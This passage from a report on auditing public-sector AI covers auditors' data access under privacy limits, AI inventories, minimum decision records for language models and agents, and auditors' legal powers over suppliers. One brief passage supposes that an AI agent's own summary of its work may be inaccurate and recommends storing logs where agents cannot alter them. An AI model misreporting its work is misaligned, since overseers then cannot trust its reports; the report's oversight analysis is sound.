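- **Parole.** The model predicted which of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years. The auditor compared the shares of Black and White people whom the model expected to reoffend.
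- **Health cover.** The model predicted which of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State had public health insurance, so that an agency could direct help to those without it. The auditor compared the groups' false positive rates and their true positive rates, and took the average of the two differences.

In each simulation, an imaginary agency trained its model on 70 per cent of the records, and the auditor used the rest. The researchers calculated the gap between the groups from complete data for 100 random divisions of the records, and found the range that contained 95 per cent of the results. Then they made the data worse and counted how many of the new estimates fell within that range. They also created versions of both cases with a very large gap by putting 95 per cent of the people with a positive prediction in the disadvantaged group.

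The simulated auditors had one of three kinds of access: summary counts, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without outputs. In the last case, they knew the model's type and settings and had to train a copy. The table gives averages over both audits and three measures of the gap. All rows except the first two are for auditors who could get the model's outputs.

| What the auditor received | Estimates within the range from complete data |
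|---|---|
| Summary counts for everyone in the audit data, with noise (ε = 0.1) | 95% |
| Summary counts for 1,000 people, with the same noise | 18% |
| A random 30% of the records | 68% |
| A random 3% of the records | 22% |
| Records without the least important variable | 60% |
| Records without the six least important variables | 26% |
| 1% of key values missing, in the disadvantaged group only | 72% |
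| 5% of key values missing, in the disadvantaged group only | 37% |
| Synthetic records, depending on the method | 4–9% |

An estimate can fall outside the range without being misleading, because the range from complete data is narrow. If the true gap is 40 points, an auditor who measures 35 will still report a problem. The researchers therefore also checked whether samples led to wrong conclusions. In the parole case, the model predicted reoffending about seven percentage points more often for Black people, but the gap was reversed in more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and 25 per cent of samples of 500. An auditor with one of those samples might have reported that the model put White people at a disadvantage.

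Missing variables caused errors when auditors had to run the model themselves on incomplete records. If the agency supplies the model's original scores, it can delete other variables without changing the measured gap. Auditors who trained a copy of the model got good results only with more data. In the parole case, they would have needed about 160 per cent more records. With 1 per cent of key values missing in the disadvantaged group, only 25 per cent of their estimates were within the range. With 20 per cent missing, the share fell only slightly, to 21 per cent.

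Synthetic data did worst. With one method, PrivBayes, the groups always appeared to be treated equally, even when the gap was very large. The study may somewhat exaggerate this weakness, because the researchers created the large gaps by assigning people to groups according to the model's predictions, a pattern that may be unusually hard for a program that imitates data to learn. But even when they used people's real race, only about one in seven estimates from synthetic data fell within the range.

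The simulated auditors also had advantages that real ones may lack. They knew everyone's race and whether each prediction had come true, they compared only two groups, and they faced one kind of data loss at a time. An auditor who wants to compare young disabled women with everyone else would need better data than the study suggests.

Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organisations routinely publish noisy summary statistics, after asking outsiders which groups and measures matter. Organisations should tell auditors the sample size and the privacy budget, so that auditors can judge how far to trust the figures. For a thorough audit, organisations should also provide real, complete records with the model's outputs, and describe everything they did to anonymise the records. The researchers advise against using synthetic data to measure fairness at all.

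*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that people should take a large gap between groups seriously even if the auditor's data were incomplete, because incomplete data are more likely to hide a gap than to exaggerate it. This is generally good advice, but when the groups were treated alike, values missing from only one of them made a gap appear. An auditor should therefore first check whether one group has missing values that the other doesn't.

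### Analysing data where they are held

Auditors can also work with complete data without taking them away. The oldest way is to visit the agency, read the code or case files on its computers and take notes. This prevents leaks in transit and gives a supplier some assurance that nobody has copied its code. It works well for questions with a short answer, such as whether a software parameter matches the specification. Statistical work is harder this way, because auditors may not be able to use their own software, and a colleague checking the result has to visit too. The agency can also see which files interest the auditors.

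A secure data environment is a controlled computer system in which auditors can analyse sensitive data without taking it away. The agency loads the records, and the auditors log in and run whatever analysis they like. Before any result leaves the system, somebody checks that it does not identify anyone. Zaccour and colleagues regard this as a reasonable compromise, and the UK's digital regulators have suggested that a third party could run a similar system for algorithms. Auditors lose little statistical evidence, but they still have to establish that the agency loaded all the records. They might compare the number of claims and the total payments with the agency's audited accounts. The system must also keep the data and the auditors' programs long enough for someone else to review the work.

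If even this gives auditors too much access, they can send a program to the agency, which runs it on the real records and returns the results. The auditors write the program using invented records with the same columns as the real ones. Synthetic data is suitable here because it only has to show whether the program works. Zaccour and colleagues mention an audit of the recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion that worked roughly like this, with noise added to the results. Because the auditors never see individual records, they may miss something that anyone reading the file would notice, such as 300 claimants with the same birthday. They must also trust the agency to run the program they sent.

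Special hardware can reduce the need for that trust. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how an enclave, a protected area of a computer, can keep its contents hidden even from the company that owns the machine. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and the agency agree on the software that will run in the enclave, and each checks that it does not copy anything out.
2. The enclave calculates a checksum of all the software it is running and signs it with a key that nobody else knows.
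3. Each party compares this checksum with the one it expects, and releases its data or tests only if they match.
4. The software runs the tests and releases only the agreed results.

The agency then can't see the auditor's secret test cases, and the auditor can't see the agency's records or the supplier's model. But both have to trust the hardware and all the software inside the enclave, including its operating system. The signature also proves only which software ran. If the agency left 10,000 embarrassing claims out of the data, the enclave would still process the rest, and the signature wouldn't show that any were missing.

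*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) goes further and puts an AI auditor inside the protected hardware. The AI auditor reads the private material and answers outsiders' questions, with a certificate for each answer. The audited organisation receives a detailed report of the AI's reasoning, encrypted so that no one else can open it. A public auditor has to be able to show why the evidence supports a conclusion, and would find this hard if it needed the audited organisation's permission to read the reasoning.

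### When limits are compatible with a sound audit

In December 2023, nearly three years after the Accellion breach, the Washington State Auditor's Office made the case against restricting its access to data. State officials were considering new rules on AI and privacy, and in *Data privacy and artificial intelligence present significant concerns* the office argued that officials could protect privacy "without blocking access to the data that independent reviewers need". The office had more than 2,000 agreements with public bodies on how to handle sensitive data. Its auditors collected as little of this data as each audit allowed, restricted who could see it and destroyed it when they no longer needed it. The office also employed cybersecurity specialists and an AI expert.

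The office has an interest in keeping its access, and listing safeguards doesn't prove that they work. The list also barely covers analysing data at the agency, even though the 2021 breach happened in a service used to transfer data. But the reply is right that the breach, while a reason to change how auditors handle claimants' data, would be a poor reason to stop them from finding out how the state lost $600 million.

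Data protection law can allow auditors enough data to detect discrimination. Zaccour and colleagues point out that the GDPR requires data to be adequate for their purpose as well as limited to what that purpose requires. A sample too small to reveal a seven-point gap is not adequate for an audit of discrimination, however well it protects privacy.

Limits do the least harm when the auditor decides what information the question requires and can ask for more as the audit proceeds. The auditor of benefits X and Y could begin with noisy totals, ask for a breakdown by benefit, and then request individual records in a secure environment, starting with benefit X, where the gap is larger. If the agency sets the limits, it can end the inquiry at the totals, perhaps without bad intent. An auditor who can't get more than the totals should say so in the report and qualify the conclusion.

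Not everyone who oversees a system needs the same access. The IMA, a UK body that protects the rights of European citizens living there, reported in August 2026 on its review of DWP's model (IMA, 2026). It discussed DWP's fairness assessment with the department and drew on assurances from other organisations, including work by the National Audit Office. Relying on such assurances avoids making another copy of claimants' records, but it works only if one of those organisations has examined the evidence itself.

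People also blame privacy for some gaps in evidence that have other causes. In early 2026, a Washington state senator introduced a bill to give the state auditor clearer access to confidential records. *Sen. Ron Muzzall moves to fix audit access gap blocking oversight* (2026) blamed the wording of state law for the auditor's difficulties in examining child care funding. In *Here's where things stand around child care fund audits in WA* (2026), the auditor, Pat McCarthy, wrote instead that the office had been unable to audit the programme fully for four years because the responsible department had not kept adequate records of its spending. In the most recent of those audits, the office questioned all $416 million the programme spent. Better access to the department's files would not have helped, because they did not contain the information.

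## Whether reliable records of AI systems exist

A right to information helps an auditor only if the information exists and is correct. Washington's auditor could ask for the child care department's spending records, but the department had not kept adequate ones. An agency that uses AI can cooperate fully and still have little to hand over. Its staff may never have recorded why they chose a variable, or may have deleted last year's inputs to protect privacy. Wrong records can do more damage than missing ones, because an auditor who receives an inaccurate test report may rely on it.

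### Auditability

Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability. A system is auditable if an independent party can check it, transparent if information about it is available, and explainable if people can understand how it works. A system can be auditable without being explainable. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its fraud model with a neural network that nobody can interpret, but keeps every version, all inputs and scores, and the results of its investigations. An auditor can still measure error rates and establish who approved each version. If another agency uses a checklist of five simple rules but overwrites the scores every night, an auditor can understand the rules but can't find out how the agency applied them last year.

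To audit an AI system, auditors need documents about its purpose, design, tests and approvals. They also need data they can trace to its source, and stored versions and logs of the system. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. Rules on what they must document are also less clear than in fields such as healthcare. The missing ethics assessments at the Australian tax office fit this description.

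Staff can write some documents after an auditor asks for them, but these are weaker evidence than records made at the time. A developer who explains in 2026 why the team chose a variable in 2022 already knows how the model turned out, and may sincerely remember better reasons than the team had.

### The Dutch trial of three algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit ran into these problems in 2020, when it tried out its new audit framework on three algorithms. The government used all of them daily:

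- a decision tree that recommended which applications from citizens officials should check
- a system that detected unusual objects for inspectors
- a facial recognition system that controlled access to a site or building.

The court reported its findings in general terms because it wanted to improve its framework rather than judge individual algorithms. For one algorithm, it found records going back several years that explained the principles and requirements. For another, the documentation was unclear, although the officials responsible had a basic understanding of how the algorithm worked.

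The biggest gaps concerned IT general controls. A shared service organisation within the government managed one algorithm and an external company managed another. The officials who used these two assumed that the controls worked, but could not give the court enough proof when it asked. A ministry managed the third algorithm itself and could supply documents on every part of the framework, though only after the auditors had explained further what they wanted on IT controls. Its staff had documented the model's parameters but not its design, so an auditor could not learn why the developers had built the model that way.

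A lack of proof that the controls worked weakens other evidence, even though it doesn't mean that they failed. An auditor who doesn't know who could change a log can't rule out that somebody did. The court recommended that ministries ask whoever manages an algorithm for formal statements about its controls, such as reports by IT auditors.

In one of the three cases, the organisation had not stored the data, to comply with privacy law. An external company had checked the data before the algorithm ran, but the court could not check them afterwards. The court concluded that the algorithm complied with privacy law, but could not establish whether it met ethical principles such as fairness.

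The court nevertheless concluded that the algorithms were not black boxes to it, because it could examine and assess them. The gaps are consistent with this conclusion, since an auditor can understand how an algorithm works and still lack evidence of how an organisation controlled it or what data it processed. The systems were also fairly simple. The court classed no more than 10 per cent of the algorithms that ministries reported to it as sophisticated, and found none that learned entirely without human involvement. Its conclusion is good evidence that complexity was not the main obstacle in 2020, but weak evidence about the large language models that agencies have adopted since.

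### Inventories of AI systems

Auditors can only ask for a system's records if they know the system exists. In the 2021 report, almost all Dutch ministries told the court that they had no complete list of their algorithms. Some said the court's questions were the first step towards making one.

The court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch) asked again three years later, this time only about AI. Its report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) ("Focus on AI in central government") covers 70 organisations, which listed 433 systems that they were using or had tried in the past five years. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

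Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 per cent, were in the government's public algorithm register. That percentage is somewhat unfair to the register, because many of the 433 were experiments or had ended, and organisations did not have to register every system. Even if all 22 were in use, the register would have covered only 18 per cent of the systems in use, and an auditor who chose systems to examine from it would have missed the rest.

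The survey has gaps too. The court did not check whether the answers were correct or complete, and it excluded military and national security systems. One organisation worried that it might be acquiring AI without knowing, because suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software.

The court also asked organisations how they would classify their systems under the EU's AI Act. The act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems but adds no obligations for minimal-risk ones. The Dutch government told parliament in November 2024 that each organisation was responsible for classifying its own systems correctly. The court pointed out that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Of the 287 systems in use or under trial, organisations classified 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk, and did not know the risk category of the other 42.

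One organisation classified systems for comparing fingerprints as minimal risk, another as limited risk and a third as high risk. All three could be right, because the category depends on what an organisation uses a system for. But an auditor who examines only the systems that organisations call high-risk will miss any high-risk system that they have misclassified. The auditor should also independently classify a random sample of the systems that organisations call low-risk.

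New York State's first AI inventory seems to have missed even well-known systems. In July 2026, Zou reported in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (2026) that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had listed AI that could directly affect the public. They listed 19 programs in all, including Google Translate and companion robots for lonely older people. The inventory included two tools used by the Department of Motor Vehicles, but not the facial recognition that the department had used since 2010 to detect fraud. One agency listed the monitoring service Dataminr. The State Police also used Dataminr but did not appear in the inventory.

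Some of the gaps may be legitimate. New York State's law, *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* (2025), excludes simple automation and allows the technology office to withhold information for security reasons. The public can't tell how many systems the office withheld. The office's director acknowledged that the list was probably "smaller than it should be". The law entitles the office to any information it needs from state agencies, but the office warned that it had not independently validated the entries it published. The state's catalogue entry, *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025), still describes the list as comprehensive.

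According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the state comptroller found that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools three years after an earlier audit, and that it relied on agencies to report their own tools.

Auditors can estimate how many systems an inventory leaves out. Zou found missing systems in contract records and public announcements, and an auditor could search these sources more systematically. Suppose an inventory lists 100 systems, and the auditor searches contracts and payments and finds 40 AI systems, 25 of which are in the inventory. If the inventory covers the same share of all systems (25 / 40, or 62.5 per cent), there are about 160 in total and about 60 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because large systems are easy to find by either method, while free tools may leave no trace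 in the accounts.

Even a complete inventory would only be a starting point. New York's inventory lists the agency, the supplier, the product, its main capability and its purpose. An auditor can use this to decide whom to ask, but it doesn't show which version an agency used or whether anyone tested it.

### Utah's review of Banjo

An inventory can also list systems that don't use AI. In 2019, Utah's attorney general awarded a contract to a company called Banjo. Its product, Live Time, was supposed to detect emergencies such as child abductions and shootings by combining data from many sources. Deseret News reported that Banjo described its service in the contract as "live artificial intelligence". According to VentureBeat, the state halted the $20.7 million contract in 2020, after news that Banjo's chief executive had committed crimes with a white supremacist group decades earlier. The attorney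 general asked the state auditor to review the product, amid concerns about privacy and biased algorithms.

The Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021) concluded that Live Time "lacked the advertised AI technology". It appeared to be a dashboard that brought together data from emergency dispatch centres, police agencies and traffic cameras. By the time of the review, however, Live Time no longer held any data from Utah, and the auditors had to rely on other evidence:

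| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| A briefing by Banjo in June 2020 | What Live Time did in a presentation that the company controlled |
| Banjo's statement that it used no techniques meeting the industry's definition of AI | The company's own position |
| A redacted copy of Banjo's bid | What the company had promised |
| Conversations with five dispatch centres | How Banjo had connected to their databases |
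| A screenshot of authorised users, and the deletion settings | How Banjo had set up its storage at the time of the review |
| An accounting firm's report on Amazon's cloud service | Whether Amazon's controls worked, but not what Banjo's software did |

The office did not report examining the source code or testing Live Time on past events, so its finding that there was no AI rests largely on what the company told and showed it. The finding is plausible, since a company that had sold its product as AI would be reluctant to admit that it wasn't. But the company's interests had also changed. Selling the product as AI had helped it win the contract, but by June 2020 it faced questions about biased algorithms, which are easier to answer if the product has no AI.

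The auditors had better evidence for their criticism of the attorney general's office, which had accepted Banjo's claims without verifying them. For example, Banjo said that Live Time had helped solve a simulated child abduction, but the office never checked whether a skilled operator could have done the same without AI.

Their evidence on discrimination was weaker. According to Utah Policy's *State Auditor announces the release of a review of Banjo, Inc*, the auditor thought that Live Time appeared to lack the algorithmic sophistication to create a risk of discrimination. But the guidance that the office attached to its review warns that bias can come from how cameras are distributed between neighbourhoods, so even a simple dashboard that displays camera images could be biased. To find out, the auditors would have needed a record of which incidents Live Time had shown to the police and where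 they had happened.

Even an earlier review might have found few such records. The settings the auditors saw would delete data within 36 hours, while Banjo said it kept most data for at most a day and some for up to a week. Quick deletion helped protect the privacy of people who had called the emergency services, but it would also have removed the evidence of how the system had treated them.

### Records that contain errors

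New York City's MyCity chatbot answers questions about business rules and public services. The city's technology office produces a weekly report on the chatbot's performance, and the report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), auditors asked the chatbot about disposing of business waste. It replied that it had no information, but gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again.

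The office also claimed an accuracy of more than 95 per cent. The auditors found that it had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions users had asked. Dividing by the number of questions, which was larger, gave an accuracy of between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent in August. The office had also left out answers it had classed as having "room for improvement".

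User feedback was similarly ambiguous. In July and August 2025, 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer gave it a thumbs down, so the auditors reported 71 per cent negative feedback. The office preferred to compare the 50 complaints with all the questions users had asked, more than 2,200, which gives about 2 per cent. Neither figure shows how many users were dissatisfied, because most users left no rating and those who got a bad answer may be more likely to leave one.

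The auditors could resolve this because they could test the chatbot themselves and had the counts behind the percentages. An agency should therefore keep the underlying records as well as the summaries its managers read.

### A minimum record of one decision

For the benefits agency, a useful record of one AI-assisted decision needs at least five items:

| Item | What the agency records | What an auditor can check with it |
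|---|---|---|
| Input | Every value the model received, as it was at the time | Whether the data were correct, and whether the model gives the same score again |
| Model version | A checksum of the model file, and the score above which it flags a claim | Which approvals and test results apply |
| Output | The score, and whether the model flagged the claim | How often the model flags different groups |
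| Human action | Who reviewed the claim, what they decided and why | Whether staff judge cases for themselves |
| Time | When the model scored the claim, and when the caseworker opened and decided it | Whether the caseworker had time to review it |

Records need to include the original inputs, because a rerun may give a different score if staff have since corrected a claimant's details. Recorded times can reveal problems that the rest of the record doesn't. For example, a caseworker who confirms 300 flags in an hour has spent an average of 12 seconds on each, regardless of the reasons given in the file.

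The agency also needs to record the 95,000 claims a year that the model doesn't flag. Without these records, an auditor can't calculate what share of single parents the model flags. If each record takes up five kilobytes, 100,000 of them need only about half a gigabyte of storage. Staff who use the system should not be able to edit the records, and corrections should appear as new entries beside the old ones.

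European law will require less than this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. These logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They need not include the model version or inputs that produced no match, so an auditor could study false matches but would need other records to find out how often the system failed to recognise someone. The EU has delayed these rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those that are part of certain regulated products.

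### Additions for language models and agents

A language model's answer depends on more than the user's question. The MyCity chatbot gave different answers depending on whether users wrote "NYC" or "nyc", and the city kept changing the information behind it. An agency therefore needs to record the exact wording of the question, the earlier conversation, the standing instructions, the settings, any filters and the text of the documents the model used. A link to a web page isn't enough, because the page may change before an auditor reads it.

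Records must also include the system's complete answer. An auditor can usually recalculate a score from a simple fraud model but may be unable to reproduce a language model's answer, especially if the supplier has withdrawn the old version. If a caseworker edits a letter that the model drafted, the agency should keep both the draft and the letter it sent, so that an auditor can tell whether the model or the caseworker made a mistake.

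Records of AI agents need to be longer, because agents carry out tasks in several steps and use other software. For example, an agent might close a benefit claim after looking up the claimant in the population register, which shows an old address. Officials correct the address a week later. An auditor who sees only the closed claim and the corrected register will probably conclude that the agent made the mistake. To avoid this, the agency has to record the agent's query and the register's response.

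For each task, the record should show who assigned it, what the agent had permission to do, every action the agent took and its result, and where a person approved or stopped the work. If one agent passes work to another, the record should also include their messages. The agency should store the record where the agents can't change it. It shouldn't rely on an agent's own summary of its work, which may be inaccurate.

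### How long to keep records

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute says the same minimum applies to organisations that use these systems. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, according to a guide by the software company Flux Point Studios.

Six months is too short for most public audits. The audit of the Australian tax office, for example, reached back 19 months. If an auditor examines all of 2027 during 2028, a decision from January 2027 has to remain on record for up to two years. The act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so an agency could justify keeping its logs longer. A reasonable rule would be to keep each record until the time for appeals has passed and auditors have finished with that year. The agency also has to keep each model version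 for at least as long as any record that refers to it, or nobody can rerun the model.

Keeping every record for years creates privacy risks. Logs of a benefits chatbot may contain users' accounts of their illnesses or debts, which hackers could steal for as long as the agency keeps them. Under the act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, logs must be kept for at least six months unless other law, "in particular" on personal data, provides otherwise. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2021 that independent auditors wanted privacy law changed for complex algorithms, because organisations had to delete so much data before anyone could audit it.

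Agencies could solve part of this problem without a new law by keeping less data about fewer people. The benefits agency might keep full records of all claims until the time for appeals has passed, then delete all but a random 5 per cent and remove names and addresses from those. In the example from the earlier sections, the model flags roughly 12 per cent of single parents and 4 per cent of other claimants. A sample of 5,000 claims would include about 500 from single parents, enough to estimate how often the model flags them to within about three percentage points, so an auditor could still see the difference between the two groups. But the sample would be of little use to a claimant who complained late, because the agency would have deleted 95 per cent of the records.

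This works less well for data such as images of faces, which can identify people even without their names. For a system that controls access to a building, it may be better to delete the images quickly and have auditors test the system on volunteers who let the auditors keep their photographs. The auditors would learn how accurately the system recognises the volunteers, but not whether it made mistakes about the people who came to the door.

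An agency should consult its auditors before deciding how long to keep data. Whatever period it chooses, it should record what it deleted, when and under which rule, and suspend deletion when an audit begins. In the Dutch case, the data were gone by the time the auditors arrived, and the only people who had checked the data worked for an outside company.

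## Whether auditors' powers reach private suppliers

When an outside company holds the records, a public auditor needs a legal right that applies to the company, or an agency that can get the records on the auditor's behalf. Audit laws generally give auditors strong rights against ministries and agencies, but differ much more in how they treat the firms that sell to those bodies.

### The international declarations

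INTOSAI's *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013) contains two statements of principle that the world's SAIs adopted in 1977 and 2007. Under the Lima Declaration, an SAI should have access to all records relating to financial management and be able to request any other information it thinks necessary. It should decide whether to work at the audited body or in its own offices, and record holders should have a deadline for handing over the records. The Mexico Declaration calls for "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to everything an SAI needs for its legal duties. This wording suits AI better, because a model's error rates are not obviously financial records.

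The Lima Declaration's section on computers says auditors should examine whether an organisation planned its computing needs, used its equipment economically and prevented misuse. It also says the audited organisation should preferably use its own expert staff. This is harder for an agency that rents a language model than it was for organisations in 1977, when the declaration was adopted.

Neither declaration deals directly with ordinary software suppliers. The Lima Declaration covers private companies in which the state has a substantial stake or a dominating influence, and institutions that receive subsidies. The Mexico Declaration goes further and would let SAIs audit the use of public money by any recipient "regardless of its legal nature". A supplier receives public money, but once it has delivered the software it can spend the payment as it likes. An auditor wants to know how the software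 works rather than how the supplier used the money.

The Lima Declaration asks SAIs to protect trade secrets in their public reports about companies with state participation. It does not suggest that auditors should be unable to see those secrets.

The declarations do not bind governments. In 2011 the United Nations General Assembly encouraged its members to apply the principles in a way that suited their national institutions, and the Mexico Declaration acknowledges that no SAI met all of its detailed provisions. If a supplier refuses a request, the auditor has to rely on national law.

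### What national laws allow

In the UK, the rules depend on the type of audit. Under the *National Audit Act 1983*, the head of the NAO can examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources, but cannot question the merits of its policy objectives. The NAO can also examine certain other bodies that get more than half their income from public funds. A software company would not qualify even if the government were its only customer, because the rule covers only bodies that the Crown appoints, or whose members it appoints, and disregards payments for goods and services.

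The NAO audits the department, not its supplier. Section 8 of the *National Audit Act 1983* gives it a right to documents it reasonably requires, but only if they are in the custody or under the control of the body it is examining. A supplier's files might count as under a department's control if the contract entitles the department to them. If the contract does not mention the files, the supplier can argue that they belong to the supplier.

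For audits of accounts, the *Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000* gives the NAO access to documents about a department's accounts, including those held by anyone who handles its financial records. A 2003 order extends this right to documents held by others, including contractors. This could help an auditor if a fraud model's scores affect figures in the accounts. The auditor would find it harder to argue that a test of how the model treats single parents is a document about the accounts.

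Local auditors in England have a right that suits outsourced systems better. They can see every document that relates to the authority they audit, under a section headed *Auditors' right to documents and information*. The right depends on what a document is about, so a council cannot put its records out of auditors' reach by having a company keep them.

Australia's *Auditor-General Act 1997* allows the Auditor-General to audit companies that are "Commonwealth partners". A Commonwealth partner is a person or body that receives federal money, directly or indirectly, because it has agreed to use the money for a government purpose or has a contract relating to that purpose. The audit can cover only the partner's work towards that purpose. For example, the Auditor-General could examine how a company built and ran a fraud model for a benefits agency, but not how it developed a similar product for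 banks.

The Australian act also separately allows the Auditor-General to direct a person in writing to answer questions or produce documents. Refusing is an offence, even if complying would incriminate the person. This makes it less important whether a company counts as a partner, because an auditor examining the agency can still send the company a notice.

In the United States, GAO can inspect the records of federal agencies and go to court if an agency withholds them. Federal law also requires most larger negotiated contracts to include a clause that lets GAO examine the records of the supplier and its subcontractors. GAO can enforce this right with a subpoena, but the records must relate directly to the contract, and the company does not have to create any that it would not otherwise keep. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court held that GAO's right under several fixed-price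 contracts for medicines did not extend to the manufacturer's general research and marketing costs. The case concerned costs and not software, but an AI developer could similarly argue that records of how it trained a model sold to thousands of customers do not relate directly to one agency's contract.

The consequences of refusal also differ. The Australian Auditor-General can rely on criminal law and GAO on the courts. Better Regulation's *Audit* reproduces a special rule on the NAO's access to documents about the Bank of England's accounts, under which the remedy for refusal is an injunction, a court order to comply. Auditors everywhere can also report a refusal to the legislature. A department whose minister has to answer questions there will probably take this more seriously than a foreign company with many other customers.

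### Access in practice

A clear right to information does not guarantee that auditors get it. According to OECD/IDI, 44 per cent of the 166 SAIs surveyed in 2023 reported timely, unconstrained and free access to the information they needed, down from 70 per cent in 2017. The SAIs judged their own access, so part of the fall could be because auditors now expect more, but a drop of 26 percentage points in six years is hard to explain by that alone.

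The survey's questions were about access in general, not about AI or suppliers. Auditors probably do not find companies easier to deal with than ministries, since companies usually have weaker duties towards them and do not answer to parliament.

OECD/IDI attribute much of the gap between law and practice to informal factors, such as political pressure and the quality of an SAI's relations with officials. In their own questionnaire, which 50 SAIs answered, informal factors made up 43 per cent of the factors reported as interfering with SAIs' independence and 58 per cent of those reported as strengthening it. An agency can obstruct an audit by answering slowly, even if it refuses nothing. If each answer takes two months and leads to another question, a ten-month audit has time for five requests at most.

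SAIs may also lack legal remedies. Only 43 per cent could appeal against interference to a supreme court or an equivalent body. The rest may gain more from a good relationship with the audited body than from a right they cannot enforce.

### One request along a supply chain

Suppose the benefits agency buys an assistant that summarises claimants' letters for its caseworkers. A software supplier built the assistant on a language model that it rents from a developer in another country. A claimant writes that her husband moved out in March. The summary leaves this out, and a caseworker who reads only the summary wrongly stops her benefit. An auditor wants to know why the assistant left out the sentence and how often this happens.

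The agency can provide the letter, the summary, the caseworker's decision and the contract. These show what went wrong in one case but not why. The supplier has the standing instructions it gives the model, the logs and its own test results. Only the developer can say how it trained the model, whether it changed the model in March, and what it knows about the model's mistakes in summarising.

| Who has the information | NAO, in a performance audit | ANAO | Connecticut's state auditors |
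|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Right of access | Right of access | Right of access |
| Supplier | Depends on whether the agency controls the documents, and so largely on the contract | Can demand information and may audit the supplier's work for the agency | Right to relevant information about the agency |
| Developer of the model | Probably no right, unless the contracts provide one | Can demand information, but may be unable to enforce this abroad | No right stated in the law |

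The Australian law goes furthest. It applies outside Australia, and a developer that the supplier pays with federal money might even be a Commonwealth partner, because the law includes money received indirectly. But the developer would also need a contract that relates to the government's purpose. If it sells the supplier the same subscription it sells everyone else, it can reasonably deny that its contract relates to benefits. And if the developer has no staff or property in Australia, the Auditor-General may have few ways to make it comply.

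The auditor will not always need to go that far. Suppose the supplier's records show that it shortened the model's instructions in February to save money. The auditor takes 500 letters that mention a change in the claimant's household and runs them through the assistant twice. The assistant leaves out the change in 40 letters (8 per cent) with the short instructions and in 10 (2 per cent) with the old ones. The supplier's decision explains most of the omissions, and the auditor can report this without learning how the developer trained the model.

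If the assistant omitted the change from 40 letters whichever set of instructions it was given, the shorter instructions would not be the cause. The auditor could still tell parliament that the assistant is unreliable and that the agency should have tested it. But the auditor may have no right to demand the information needed to find out whether the developer already knew about the problem.

The supplier in the middle of the chain is therefore often the most important source of evidence. It usually decides which model to use, what instructions to give it and how to test the result. If the agency negotiated its contract with the supplier badly, the auditor can lose access to evidence that would have answered most of the audit's questions.

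### The dispute in Connecticut

Connecticut's Auditors of Public Accounts had this kind of problem with a company that processed food benefits. The case did not involve AI, but auditors of an AI system would need similar data. In their 2019 annual report to the state legislature, the Connecticut auditors wrote that they had wanted payment data from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. They planned to establish what normal use looked like and then search for unusual transactions.

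*Auditors say third-party vendors withholding information, demanding money for state data* identifies the company as Conduent. The article is by the Yankee Institute, a Connecticut advocacy group, and quotes the auditors' report. Conduent loaded the benefits onto debit cards under a seven-year, $14.4 million contract. The auditors said the company would not provide the data without a change to the contract and a payment. They saw no "basis for the state or its agents to pay for its own data".

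State contracts already contained a clause letting the auditors and the contracting agency monitor and audit the contract. The clause evidently did not specify who would pay to extract the data. A spokesman for the Department of Social Services, which had signed the contract, told the Yankee Institute that he believed the company had given access to its data warehouse, and that the cost was for producing additional data that were not readily available.

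Both accounts can be true, because a company may have every transaction on its computers and still need several days of a programmer's time to put five years of them into a usable file. The auditors were right that the state should not have to buy back information about its own programme, but the work cost money, and nobody had agreed in advance who would do it.

The dispute also affected the agency's own control of the contract. Conduent had performance goals, and the auditors testified that the agency could not tell whether a supplier had met such goals without complete and accurate payment data. The agency had to rely on the supplier's reports. The auditors added that many other suppliers hindered access to information by citing confidentiality or proprietary concerns.

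The auditors asked for a change in the law. A bill passed the state senate unanimously, but the house never voted on it. The legislature changed the law in 2021. The current law, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Auditors of Public Accounts* (2026), lets the auditors examine relevant information about an agency that a company under contract with that agency possesses or controls. The company must provide it on demand, in the format the auditors choose, at no cost to them or the agency.

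A second provision in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 21-145* (2021) requires any contract that a state agency signs, renews or amends from October 2021 to let the agency obtain data concerning the contract on the same terms. This is sensible, because an agency should not have to wait for an audit to find out how its supplier is performing.

The new law would probably have settled the argument over the SNAP data, since the company is now responsible for putting existing transactions into another format. The law is less clear about requests for information that does not yet exist. If auditors asked a supplier to rerun last year's claims through an old version of its model, the scores would be new information, and the company could argue that it does not possess them. The law also does not mention subcontractors or state a penalty for a company that refuses.

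Suppliers will presumably include the cost of such requests in their prices, but the increase may be small. If a request every other year cost the company $20,000, the average would be $10,000 a year, or about 0.5 per cent of a contract worth roughly $2 million a year. The state would still pay for the work, but it would know the price before signing, and the supplier could not raise it because of an audit.

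### Contract terms that secure access

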